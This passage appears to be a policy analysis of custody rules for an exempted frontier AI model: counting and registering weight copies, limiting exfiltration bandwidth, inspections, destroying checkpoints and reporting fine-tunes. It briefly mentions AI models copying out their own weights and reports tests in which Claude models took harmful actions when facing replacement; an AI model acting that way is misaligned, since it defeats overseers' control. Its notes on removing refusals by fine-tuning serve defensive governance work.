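To reduce the number of sessions, the agency could first try new prompts and tools on a published model of similar size. If they made little difference, it could wait until the next scheduled test to examine the exempted model again. This method can fail, because a technique that does nothing for one model may help another.

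The July 2026 text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is not law, would require applicants for a licence to assess developers to explain how their methods would keep pace with changes in AI. An organisation would lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete. The bill also counts some new features, and the release of a model's weights, as substantial modifications if they call for a new risk assessment.

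An exemption could require a yearly test and extra tests after events such as a large gain on the published model or a plan to give the exempted model new tools. Each new result should be dated and listed alongside the earlier ones. METR (2026) did something similar when Anthropic planned changes to a February risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. With such a record, the agency could see whether a higher score came from a better prompt, a new tool or more attempts.

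## Counting copies and declaring where they are stored

A custody declaration has to give the number of copies of the weights. For the example model, an honest developer could report one copy or 503 on the same day, depending on what it counts as a copy.

### From one copy to 503

The final weights take up 480 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. A full checkpoint takes up about 3.4 terabytes, at 14 bytes per parameter, because it also holds a more precise version of each weight (four bytes) and the two running averages needed to resume training (four bytes each). If the developer keeps fifty of its 200 checkpoints in this form after inspectors have finished re-running parts of the training, those fifty take up 168 terabytes.

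Some months later, the developer uses 200 servers to offer the model to customers. Each server has eight H100s with a total of 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole model. Each server also keeps the file on a local drive so it can restart without fetching 480 gigabytes over the network.

| Copies | Number | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights in the main storage system | 1 | 1 |
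| Backups of the final weights, one on site and one elsewhere | 2 | 3 |
| Full checkpoints | 50 | 53 |
| One backup of each checkpoint | 50 | 103 |
| Local drives of the 200 servers | 200 | 303 |
| Memory of the 200 servers | 200 | 503 |

A workable definition of a copy would cover any data from which the holder could run the model or rebuild its weights. An encrypted file would count, because its holder may have the key or get it later. So would an 8-bit version, which is strictly a derivative model but behaves almost like the original. A file split across two drives would count as one copy if the same organisation can reach both halves, since otherwise a developer could avoid declaring any copies by splitting every file.

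Early checkpoints are a harder case, since a model saved near the start of training can do very little. The thresholds in the MIRI draft offer one way to sort them. If the 200 checkpoints are evenly spaced, each adds 9 × 10^21 FLOP. Only the first is below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require approval, and the 112th is the first above 10^24, the limit for runs without an exemption. If the developer keeps every fourth checkpoint, 23 of the fifty are above that limit. The agency could accept shorter entries for the other 27, although anyone who stole one could resume training from it.

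Copies in memory are too short-lived to list one at a time. If each of the 200 servers restarts once a week, together they create and erase 10,400 copies a year. The register could list copies in three ways.

| How to list | Which copies | Entries in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Singly | Final weights, checkpoints, backups, and anything on a removable drive or outside the approved data centres | 103 |
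| By site | Files on the servers' local drives | 1 |
| By class | Copies in memory, with the highest number at any one time | 1 |

Grouping reduces 503 entries to 105, but it also makes an extra copy easier to hide, because one more drive is hard to notice among 200. The site entry should therefore list every server's serial number, so that an inspector can check the list against the machines in the room.

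### Registers in law and in drafts

The EU comes closest to requiring such a register. Under the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models keep "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". They also set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices and regularly inspect their sites for unauthorised people and equipment. The European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

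The EU registry is internal, and the appendix that calls for it has no provision for sending it to the Commission. The registry covers only weights that the developer has not released. Because the appendix refers to stored parameters, a developer might also leave out the 200 copies in memory.

The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The example model would probably qualify for this exception, since developers have already published much larger models. It is reasonable to object to guarding it at all, because a thief could get something better for free. The objection is weaker if the model learned something during the exempted run that public models lack, for instance from unpublished laboratory data.

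The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is vaguer and also voluntary. Under the code, developers should keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, track them and protect confidential weights proportionately, according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025).

The United States briefly required developers to tell the government who had their weights. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on who owned and possessed the weights of powerful models, and on the physical and cyber defences protecting them. The department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) for companies training models with more than 10^26 operations or acquiring very large computing clusters. President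 Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

The proposed rule would have required companies to notify the department every quarter of their current activities and those planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent them questions, including some about the weights, and they would have had 30 days to answer. Officials estimated that up to 15 companies were above the thresholds and that all the reporting would take 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

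Because the rule tied reporting to training activity, a company that stopped training large models could stop reporting after seven quarterly statements that it had nothing to declare, even if it still had the weights. A custody duty for exempted models has to depend on possession of the weights instead.

*AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes national registers of AI models to which developers would need to report only twice a year. They would confirm or update each entry and describe the security standards protecting the model's key components. The proposal's summary of suggested fields covers size, compute, training data and hardware, but not the number of copies or their locations.

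The most detailed model for a register of copies is the chip register in the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would give the agency the location, type and quantity of the AI chips in its large clusters, along with how they are connected and their serial numbers where available. The agency could also demand chain-of-custody records when chips move. The draft would count broken and surplus chips as working until the agency certifies their destruction, which would prevent a state from writing off chips it has kept.

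Unlike chips, exact copies of a file have no serial numbers of their own, and they all have the same hash. The hash identifies the model but cannot distinguish one copy from another, so a register of weights has to use the serial number of the device that stores each copy. In the 90 days between the draft's updates, someone with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send the example model's file more than 20,000 times.

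### A register entry

The entry below is invented, for the off-site backup of the final weights.

| Field | Possible entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Copy number | 0003 | Distinguishes copies that have the same hash |
| Contents | Final weights, 16-bit, with the lodged hash | Links the copy to the final report |
| Holder | The developer, with a named custodian | Gives the agency someone to question |
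| Location | Site B, vault 2, drive serial number | Lets an inspector find it |
| Origin | Copied from 0001, with date, time and the two approving staff | Shows which copying was authorised |
| Form | Encrypted, disconnected from any network | Shows how someone could reach it |
| Key | In a hardware module at site A, needing two people to use | Shows who could read the file |
| Access | Four people, list last reviewed in October | Limits the suspects after a leak |
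| Protection | Attackers the defences should stop, and date of the last outside test | Shows where security is weak |
| Last check | Date, inspector and result of the hash comparison | Shows how old the evidence is |
| Status | Held, moved or erased, with a link to the next entry | Prevents a copy from dropping off the list |

The key needs its own field because it can be stored separately from the file. Under the EU Code, developers store keys in a dedicated security chip. A thief can't use an encrypted drive without the key, but a newly stolen key unlocks the whole model if the thief also has an old encrypted backup.

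A developer could alter the register before an inspection. To make this detectable, each new entry could include the hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry would change every later hash. Every evening the developer would send the latest hash, 32 bytes long, to the agency. An inspector visiting a year later could recompute the chain and compare it with the hashes the agency had received. This would expose altered or removed entries, but not a copy that nobody had recorded.

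### Protection levels

The agency learns more from a statement of which attackers the defences should stop than from a list of security measures, since even a badly run site can have guards and encryption. The EU Code describes one such attacker as a team of about ten experienced professionals, working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. The team already has the infrastructure for major cyberattacks, but no access to the developer.

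Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 study of weight security by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's five security levels range from defences that should stop amateurs to those that should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The EU Code's team of ten corresponds to the third level. RAND's researchers expected that protection against the strongest attackers would take much more investment over several years.

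The third level seems low for weights trained under a moratorium. The example run's declared work cost about $3 million, so a team with a third of that budget might gain by stealing the model even if it could train one of its own. A moratorium would raise the model's value to thieves, because they could no longer legally train an equivalent. Governments would also have a motive to steal it, but the EU Code's definition of outside attackers excludes them.

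The Code also covers accidental leaks and insiders, who could be senior managers, disgruntled employees, planted spies or AI models that copy out their own weights. To guard against insiders, developers carry out background checks, limit how many people can access the weights and review permissions at least every six months. They also isolate models from the surrounding systems and test staff integrity from time to time.

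A thief needs only one copy, so the model is only as safe as its least protected copy. In the example, that is probably one of the 200 copies in memory rather than a backup. A developer following the Code encrypts weights in storage and decrypts them only into memory, for legitimate use. The 303 stored copies would then be unreadable without a key, but the copies in memory would be exposed to anyone who took control of a server. The developer can reduce this exposure with Confidential Computing, a chip feature that protects data during use. The class entry for memory copies can be brief about their number, but it should describe their protection in full.

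### Keeping the weights at a few sites

Scher and Thiergart suggest confining weights to a data centre with strong security and close monitoring. They want to make it possible to monitor every use of a deployed model, which requires knowing where all the copies run. Confinement would also make the number of copies less important. If inspectors trust that weights cannot leave the site, an engineer who makes three extra copies there has only made a bookkeeping error.

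The example developer could keep the main storage and the 200 servers at site A, and the off-site backups in a disconnected vault at site B. Customers would send questions to site A and receive answers without needing the weights.

Two sites still protect against a fire or a long power failure. The main drawback is for customers who want to run the model themselves. A hospital might refuse to send patient records to a distant data centre, and an exemption for medical AI would be much less useful if hospitals could not use the model. The agency could approve the hospital as an additional site, but approving fifty hospitals this way would weaken the arrangement, because the agency would have to watch all of them and most would be run by people with no experience of guarding weights.

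Chips could eventually help to show where a model is. Baker and colleagues list this as an open engineering problem for on-chip security features, because the operator might disguise what its software is doing. Until someone solves it, inspectors have to watch buildings and network connections.

### Searching for undeclared copies

Accounting for every copy in the register does not prove that no other copy exists, because copying leaves the original in place. A thief may have taken an undeclared copy, or the developer may have hidden it. The developer can use its own alarms and logs to catch a thief, but they are not reliable for detecting copies it has hidden itself, because it can switch them off.

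#### Limits on outgoing traffic

The example model's file contains 3.84 trillion bits, so the time it takes to leave a site depends on the connection.

| Outgoing capacity available to the thief | Time to send 480 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 6 minutes 24 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | About an hour |
| 100 megabits per second | About 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 44 days |
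| 10 kilobits per second | 12 years |

At 10% utilisation, the 200 servers would generate about 2.6 million tokens a second, or about 84 megabits per second at four bytes per token. The agency could therefore limit site A's outgoing connection to 100 megabits per second without affecting customers. Sending out the whole file would then take 11 hours at full capacity, and customers would notice that the service had stopped. A thief could instead use 1% of the capacity for 44 days, or for 22 days after converting the weights to 8 bits. The limit would allow more time for other checks but would not make theft impossible. The vault at site B needs no outgoing connection.

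The MIRI draft already includes a bandwidth figure, but it defines a cluster. Chips in separate servers count as connected if the links between the servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second. A link of exactly that speed could transfer the example model in about two and a half minutes. A limit for protecting weights has to be hundreds of times lower and apply at the edge of the site.

None of this would stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building. To prevent that, the site needs searches at the door and a ban on portable storage.

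#### Access logs

Logs can show who opened the file and how much of it they read. The agency can partly reconcile this reading with other records, although it cannot reconcile the number of copies in the same way. Suppose the main storage system sent out 19.68 terabytes of the final weights in one month, which is 41 complete files. If the register and the servers' records account for only 40 of them, someone may have made an unrecorded copy.

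A thief could avoid this check by copying from a server's drive or memory, so all 200 servers would need similar records. A dishonest developer could alter logs on its own computers, but a counter on the network cable, under the agency's seal, would be harder to falsify.

Even an honest search can miss things, as Anthropic's first search of its test transcripts did. A developer looking for forgotten checkpoints would be most likely to miss them in old backups and on clusters it no longer uses.

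#### Inspections

Inspectors can search for copies without starting from the developer's list. At site A, they could search every drive for pieces that match the hash tree of the declared weights. Suppose the site has 5,000 drives of eight terabytes each, or 40 petabytes in total. With 100 processor cores, each handling one gigabyte a second, the search would take just under five days. If a hidden copy were on a single drive and the inspectors had time to search only 500, they would have a one in ten chance of searching that drive.

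This method would find an exact copy that an honest developer had forgotten, but not one that someone had encrypted or converted. Inspectors could still ask the developer to explain every large block of unreadable data, which would be tedious but would narrow the search.

Simpler methods are enough for the offline backups. Inspectors can put the drives in a container, seal it and check the seal on the next visit. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. The seal would show whether anyone had opened the container, but not whether someone had made another copy before it was sealed, so inspectors would need to be present when the developer wrote the backup.

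Under Article X of the MIRI draft, states can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The Executive Council must agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Once the council calls for an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to grant access. During that time, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it.

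This procedure suits chips much better than weights. An operator would find it difficult to move 1,000 chips out of a building and past a cordon within a day. The operator could send the weights file off-site 225 times in that time over a 10-gigabit connection, then erase the original. The article does not mention cutting or monitoring the site's network connection, which would have to happen before the operator learned of the inspection.

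Inspectors may also lack the legal power to search for undeclared copies. Challenge inspections require credible information about "dangerous AI activities", meaning those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating superintelligence, and keeping an undeclared copy of the weights on a drive may not qualify. An exemption could close this gap by making consent to such searches a condition of the permit.

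#### Whistleblowers and intelligence

An employee who knows of a hidden copy could report it without any new technology. Article X would protect people who reveal the "falsification of declarations", among other violations. Their employers could not enforce confidentiality agreements against them, and member states would offer them and their families asylum.

Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. As a rough illustration, if each person who knows about a hidden copy has an independent 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 64% when 20 people know and 14% when three know. Hiding a second cluster of chips takes many people, but one person may be able to hide a drive alone, leaving nobody else who could report it.

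Interviews have a similar weakness, since they fail if accomplices can lie convincingly. Intelligence agencies could intercept messages, recruit sources or break into computers. Scher and colleagues note that satellite images and documents from member states have helped the IAEA, as with Iran's undeclared enrichment. A satellite could not photograph an undeclared copy of the weights, so the agency would have to rely on documents, communications and people.

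The percentages above come from assumptions, and there is little evidence from real trials. Even an honest developer cannot know that no other copy exists, so the agency should not ask developers to certify it. It could instead ask for a statement that the developer knows of no other copy, with a record of the systems it searched, the methods it used and the places it could not search. If a forgotten checkpoint turned up later, that record would help show whether the developer had been careless or dishonest.

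### Keeping the list secret

A thief who obtained a complete register would learn where every copy is, who can open it and which site has gone longest without a security test. Commerce Department officials recognised this problem in 2024, when they called the information they wanted to collect extremely sensitive and invited advice on how to store it. By law, they would have had to keep it confidential unless the president decided that withholding it was contrary to the national defence.

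Article X of the MIRI draft expressly requires the agency to share registers with the United States and China, so the list would go to two foreign governments, or to one if the developer was American or Chinese. A French developer that declared its backup vault to the agency would also be declaring it to the American and Chinese governments.

Both governments might one day want to attack the vault, and Article XII permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort against attempts to build superintelligence. An authorised run should not count as such an attempt, but relations between the governments could break down after the run, when they would already have the list.

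Scher and colleagues see this vulnerability as partly useful for chips, because concentrating them in known places makes them easier to watch and disable, which should deter a state from breaking the treaty. The argument is weaker for weights. An attacker who destroyed all 503 declared copies could not be sure of having destroyed the model, since one hidden drive would be enough to restore it. A developer or state that feared such an attack would also have a reason to keep a drive off the list, so the agency can trust the declarations less as declaring a location becomes more dangerous.

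The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a comparable risk in START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, when they exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their declared strategic weapons under a classified agreement. Scher and colleagues cite this exchange as a precedent for declaring the location of chips. It shows that rivals can give each other lists of targets if both do so and keep the lists from the public. The French developer, however, would get nothing in return. The address of a server and the names of the people who hold its keys could also help someone steal a model, whereas knowing where a missile was did not help anyone copy it.

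It would be safer to give each group only the part of the register that it needs.

| Who | What they could see |
|---|---|
| The public | The developer's name, the date of the declaration and the hash of the final weights |
| Member states | The number of copies and the countries that host them |
| Agency headquarters, and so the American and Chinese governments | The approved sites, the number of copies at each and the required protection level |
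| Inspectors at the site | The full register, including devices, keys, staff and test results |

Under Article X as drafted, the agency can withhold the last row from the two governments only if its inspectors leave that information on the developer's premises. They would have to read the full register there, as IAEA inspectors do with especially sensitive designs, and report only whether it was in order. The draft already lets the agency give foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive data centres and rely more on automated checks. Extending that rule to registers of weights would be a modest change, although Washington and Beijing might object to any limit on what they receive.

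The agency would still need assurance that the developer was not writing the detailed entries to suit each inspection. The developer could add a long random number to each entry, hash the two together and lodge only the hash. The random number would stop a spy from hashing likely entries for known data centres and looking for a match. For the 105 entries in the example, the agency would receive 3,360 bytes that revealed no locations. When inspectors chose an entry to check, the developer would show them its text and random number, and they would recompute the hash and compare it with the one lodged. If inspectors found a copy of the weights on a drive, the developer would have to produce an entry for that copy whose hash it had lodged before they arrived.

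Keeping the register secret makes whistleblowing harder, because an engineer who sees an unfamiliar copy on a server cannot tell whether the developer has declared it. The agency could let staff submit a device's serial number through a confidential channel, and an inspector could compare it with the register on the next visit. The engineer could do this without seeing the register or being identified to the developer.

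## Keeping or destroying checkpoints and surplus copies

After inspectors finish re-running parts of the training, the developer of the example model still has 200 full checkpoints. They are the best evidence of how the run went, but each is also a usable model that a thief could train further.

The checkpoint from the end of pre-training needs at least as much protection as the final weights. Producing it takes more than nine-tenths of the run's compute, and it has had none of the post-training in which developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Stealing it instead of the finished model would mainly save a thief effort, since some fine-tuning could probably remove the finished model's refusals.

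### Three rules for checkpoints

An exemption could require the developer to keep every checkpoint under seal, keep a sample, or destroy them all after the review.

| Rule | What inspectors can still check | What a thief could still take |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all 200 | Any stretch of the run, for about $13,000 each | 200 checkpoints, 89 of them above 10^24 FLOP |
| Keep every fourth | Any stretch, for about $50,000 each | 50 checkpoints, 23 of them above 10^24 FLOP |
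| Destroy all | Only whether a file found later matches a destroyed checkpoint's hash | No checkpoints, only the final weights |

Checking a sample takes more computation because each gap between kept checkpoints covers four of the original stretches. The agency could avoid this by keeping 25 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, chosen at random after the developer had lodged all the hashes. Re-runs would still take little computation, but nobody could check the other seven-eighths of the run again. If the developer had fabricated a tenth of the stretches, the 25 pairs would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of them.

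Sampling reduces the risk of theft less than the table suggests. A vault with 50 checkpoints is about as attractive to a thief, who needs only one from late in the run, as a vault with 200. Which checkpoints remain matters more than how many. The 111 below 10^24 FLOP could stay in storage for years at fairly low risk. The other 89 are more dangerous, but they would also help show whether the developer had trained past its cap.

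A developer that had deceived the reviewers would welcome a rule requiring it to destroy everything after the review. A sensible compromise would be to seal all the checkpoints until the agency has accepted the final report and the period for disputing it has ended. The developer could then destroy most of the late checkpoints.

### Erasing a drive

Deleting a file normally removes only its entry in the drive's index, and the data stays until something overwrites it. The current US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidance on removing data more thoroughly is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which replaced a 2014 version. A public draft with the same title (NIST, 2025) defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so a developer has to decide which attackers it wants to defeat before it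 chooses a method.

Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-88* summarises the guidance's three levels of data removal. The owner can "clear" a drive by overwriting the storage that users can reach, which prevents casual recovery. The owner can "purge" it with stronger methods, such as destroying the encryption key, which should prevent recovery even by a sophisticated laboratory. The owner can also "destroy" the drive by shredding or burning it.

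Clearing is a poor choice for weights on solid-state drives. These drives have spare capacity and move data around to spread wear, so an overwrite can miss some of the old data. A small fragment of the weights would be of little use to a thief, but the developer cannot easily find out how much survived.

Destroying keys is much faster. If the developer had encrypted each checkpoint with its own 256-bit key from the start, it could make all 680 terabytes unreadable by erasing 6,400 bytes. This would also work for backups in a distant vault. But anyone who had written down a key could still read that checkpoint. The new guidance (NIST, 2025) covers how to erase keys and when an owner may rely on keys managed outside the drive, a question that would also arise if a key were split between the developer and the agency.

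For most other methods, the guidance now refers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications, or a standard that the organisation has approved. An exemption would need to name a standard, since otherwise the developer could approve its own. Inspectors also can't see what happens inside a drive when it carries out an erase command. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* bulletin lists trust in manufacturers' versions of these commands among the revision's subjects.

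Cloud storage adds another difficulty, because the customer never handles the drives. NIST introduced "logical sanitization" for such cases in the July 2025 draft. Keeping exempted weights off shared storage would be simpler.

Shredding the drives is the easiest method for an inspector to check. The 200 checkpoints and one backup of each would fill 200 eight-terabyte drives, with two copies on each drive. Replacing the drives at an assumed $300 each would cost $60,000, or about 2% of the cost of the run's declared work.

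### Proving the erasure to an inspector

Before the developer shreds a drive, the inspector should hash the file on it and compare the result with the lodged hash. Otherwise the developer could shred a drive full of random numbers and keep the real checkpoint. The inspector would then watch the destruction, record the drive's serial number and sign a certificate.

Article V of the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, sets out a similar procedure for AI chips. States may not destroy chips without oversight. They must use methods the agency has approved and submit a destruction certificate, and they may not salvage or resell the parts without permission. The ban on unsupervised destruction would be useful for checkpoints too, because a developer could otherwise delete the evidence of a breach. But a certificate gives less assurance for weights, because other copies may remain.

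If the developer wants to reuse a device, it could offer a cryptographic proof of erasure instead. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works. The inspector's computer sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for randomly chosen blocks of that data. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that can return any block has no room left for its old contents.

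The device could cheat by passing the questions to an accomplice that had stored the random data. Earlier methods prevented this by isolating the device, for instance by jamming its signals. Bursuc and colleagues instead time each answer, so help from far away arrives too late. They also offer a version in which the inspector sends only a short starting value, which the device uses to calculate the data that fills its memory. The device can't recalculate a missing block in time to answer.

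Memory-erasure protocols were designed to remove malware from cheap household devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven of them on three small processors with 138 to 440 kilobytes of memory. All seven were feasible, though they took several seconds on slow devices, and none was best in every setting. They are not designed to stop a laboratory from recovering the old data.

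Timed erasure tests are harder to use on an eight-terabyte drive. Filling the drive at 200 megabytes per second would take about 11 hours. A hard drive also needs several milliseconds to find a block, long enough for a signal to reach a computer hundreds of kilometres away and return, so inspectors would have to disconnect the network anyway. Nearly complete erasure is also not enough. In an example from Gil-Pons and colleagues, 71 timed questions guarantee the erasure of 90% of an eight-kilobyte memory. If 90% of an eight-terabyte drive were erased, the remaining 800 gigabytes could hold the example model's entire file.

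Even a perfect proof of erasure covers only one device. The developer could copy the weights to another device, erase the first and still receive a valid certificate.

### Real orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy AI models built from improperly obtained data. It first used this remedy in 2019, according to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a legal critique. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* reports that the 2019 order against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica covered algorithms as well as data.

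The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* contains the terms of the order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The settlement with WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-management app for children, used nearly the same wording, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022). A court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022, according to the FTC.

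The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters. The FTC's proposed order required the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. The HIPAA Journal's *FTC Prohibits Rite Aid from Using Facial Technology System for Surveillance* gives the deadlines.

| Company | What it had to destroy | Deadline | Confirmation |
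|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Models built wholly or partly from app users' biometric data | 90 days | Statement sworn under penalty of perjury |
| WW and Kurbo | Models built wholly or partly from children's data | 90 days | Statement sworn under penalty of perjury |
| Rite Aid | Photos, videos and algorithms developed from them | 45 days for photos and videos; 60 days to instruct third parties to delete theirs | Yearly certificate of compliance from the chief executive |

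The Everalbum order lasts 20 years and binds the company's successors. The FTC can demand further sworn reports and records on ten days' notice, and can interview staff who agree. A year after the order, the company, by then renamed Paravision, filed a compliance report that covers the deletion in one sentence. In that sentence, the company states that it had sent, on time, its written statements confirming the deletion, but it does not give the method, the devices or the number of copies. The sworn statements may have contained more, but an agency could not rely on a report like this one to confirm that model weights had been deleted.

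The Rite Aid case illustrates the risk of relying on a company's own paperwork. The FTC accused the company of violating a 2010 data security order, in part by carrying out many security assessments of its contractors orally, without keeping records to support them.

A 2026 case shows how long a company can keep a model after the act that made it improper. The dating site OkCupid gave user photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted three million photos, and it also said it had deleted the facial-recognition models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. A deletion certificate issued 12 years after the photos were shared is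 weak evidence about any copies that had already left the company.

The FTC may now be abandoning the remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that neither its settlement with OkCupid nor a recent one with Disney required any deletion. They quote FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people regard such deletions as "the more extreme measures".

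Sanders and Casar propose going much further, with officials supervising both the destruction of superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. The summary of their bill gives no method or deadline for either.

### Reasons to keep the weights

Researchers may want to compare an old model with newer ones, or to repeat a published experiment that used it. Courts may need it too. If the example model had helped doctors choose treatments and patients later sued, experts would want to test the exact version the doctors used.

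Because some material might be needed as evidence, the Everalbum order let the company keep anything that a court or another law required. The company had to describe what it was keeping and name the legal basis. Once the legal requirement ended, it had 30 days to swear a second statement that the material was gone. An exemption could use the same rule for checkpoints.

Some developers have also promised not to delete their models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025 and still in place in October 2026, requires the company to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also covers models deployed for significant internal use from its publication onward. Anthropic says it wants to be able to make old models available again.

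Anthropic gives four reasons for keeping the weights of retired models. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will make such behaviour less likely. Most speculatively, models might have interests that matter morally. The company also interviews models before it retires them and keeps the records with the weights.

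A developer can preserve a model's weights without keeping the model in service. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company declined to promise continued access to every model because the cost rises with each one it serves.

The blog post *Model weight preservation* calls Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights a good precedent but doubts that it does much directly. *On model weight preservation* raises a more serious objection for a moratorium, arguing that Anthropic should break this promise if a model turns out to be extremely dangerous, because someone might steal the stored weights or an AI might copy them out.

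Checkpoints cause less conflict. Anthropic's promise covers models that it has released or used heavily, so a developer with the same policy could destroy most intermediate checkpoints and surplus copies. The developer could keep the promise with one well-guarded copy of the final weights and a backup. A conflict would arise only if the agency ordered the developer to destroy the model itself.

### When an exemption expires or is revoked

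Article IV of the MIRI draft has no rule for weights when a carveout ends. A state that discovers an illegal run must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the agency's approval. But the article does not specify what happens to the run's existing checkpoints.

An exemption should set separate end dates for permission to train the model and permission to use it. When permission to use it expires, the developer could apply for a renewal, seal the weights or destroy them. The developer would have to account for the weights until it had destroyed every known copy. This would avoid the mistake countries made with leftover methyl bromide. Hospitals that relied on the model would need several months' notice.

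If the agency revokes an exemption early, its response should depend on the reason. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* distinguishes harm done in creating a model from harm done in using it, and argues that deletion is often the wrong remedy. If the developer exceeded its training cap, destroying the weights takes away what it gained. If a customer misused a properly trained model, cutting off that customer may be enough. A model that proves far more dangerous than expected may have to be destroyed even if nobody broke a rule.

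The FTC's 90 days would be too long for weights, because a thief with a one-megabit-per-second connection could send out the example model's file twice in that time. But deleting the files immediately could destroy evidence, so the agency would need to freeze them first. A possible timetable for revocation is below.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Before the developer is told | Inspectors arrive and monitor the site's outgoing connections |
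| Same day | The developer shuts down the service and stops all copying and deletion; inspectors seal the stored copies |
| Within a week | The developer names everyone who has received the weights and instructs them to stop using them |
| Within 30 days | Inspectors witness the destruction of all copies except one sealed set of evidence, and the developer swears that it knows of no others |
| Within 30 days of the case ending | Inspectors witness the destruction of the evidence, and the developer swears a second statement |

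The shutdown would erase the 200 copies in the servers' memory. The copies on the servers' drives would take longer to erase, unless the developer had encrypted them and could destroy the keys.

The developer might also go out of business. Everalbum had to tell the FTC about a bankruptcy within 14 days after filing, but a developer holding weights should give notice before it files, while the staff who guard the weights still have jobs. The Sanders-Casar bill would punish companies with a "corporate death penalty". If that means dissolving the company, someone else would have to take charge of the weights first, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for the custody declaration.

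The agency should keep the hashes after the weights are gone. If an exact copy turned up years later, the agency could use its hash to look up who had sworn that no other copy was known.

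## Reporting fine-tunes and other derivative models

A hash in the final report identifies exact copies of the example model, but it won't match a copy once someone changes the weights. An exemption would therefore also need to require reports of derivative models, meaning models that anyone makes from the declared weights or their outputs.

### Ways to make a derivative

The table shows the estimated computing needed for six methods. The estimates are based on the example model, a price of $2 per chip-hour, and H100s running at 40% utilisation for training and 10% for generating text.

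| Method | What changes | FLOP | Chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | Every weight can move, usually slightly | 1.8 × 10^19 | $25 |
| Add-on weights, same data | The original file stays as it was and gains a small companion | 1.2 × 10^19 | $17 |
| Compression to fewer bits | Rounding alters nearly every number | About 10^12 | Almost nothing |
| Merging with a sister model | Averaging alters nearly every number | About 10^12 | Almost nothing |
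| Continued pre-training on 500 billion tokens | Every weight can move, often a lot | 9 × 10^22 | $126,000 |
| Distillation on 5 billion tokens | A different model learns from this one's answers | 1.2 × 10^21 | $3,000 |

In full fine-tuning, the developer resumes training on a narrower set of examples, such as a hospital's anonymised notes. This takes little computation, but the chips must hold the full training state of about 3.4 terabytes at once, which requires more than forty H100s. Even brief training can raise a model's scores, as it did for the Llama model that Erben and colleagues described. It can probably also undo a model's refusals if every request in the examples is fulfilled.

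Add-on weights need far less memory. In the most common technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of corrections. For a table of 8,000 by 8,000 weights (64 million numbers), LoRA trains two thin tables of 8,000 by 16 (256,000 numbers in total) and multiplies them to get a correction for each weight. At that ratio, an add-on for the whole example model would take up about 1.9 gigabytes, and sixteen unmonitored H100s should have enough memory to train it. An inspector who hashed the main file would get a match even if the add-on had stopped the model from refusing any request, so the register has to list each add-on as a separate file.

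Compression mostly affects who can run the model. At 4 bits per weight, the example model takes up 120 gigabytes and fits on two H100s, while the 16-bit version needs at least seven. A compressed model usually loses only a little ability, as with Solberg's whole-number models.

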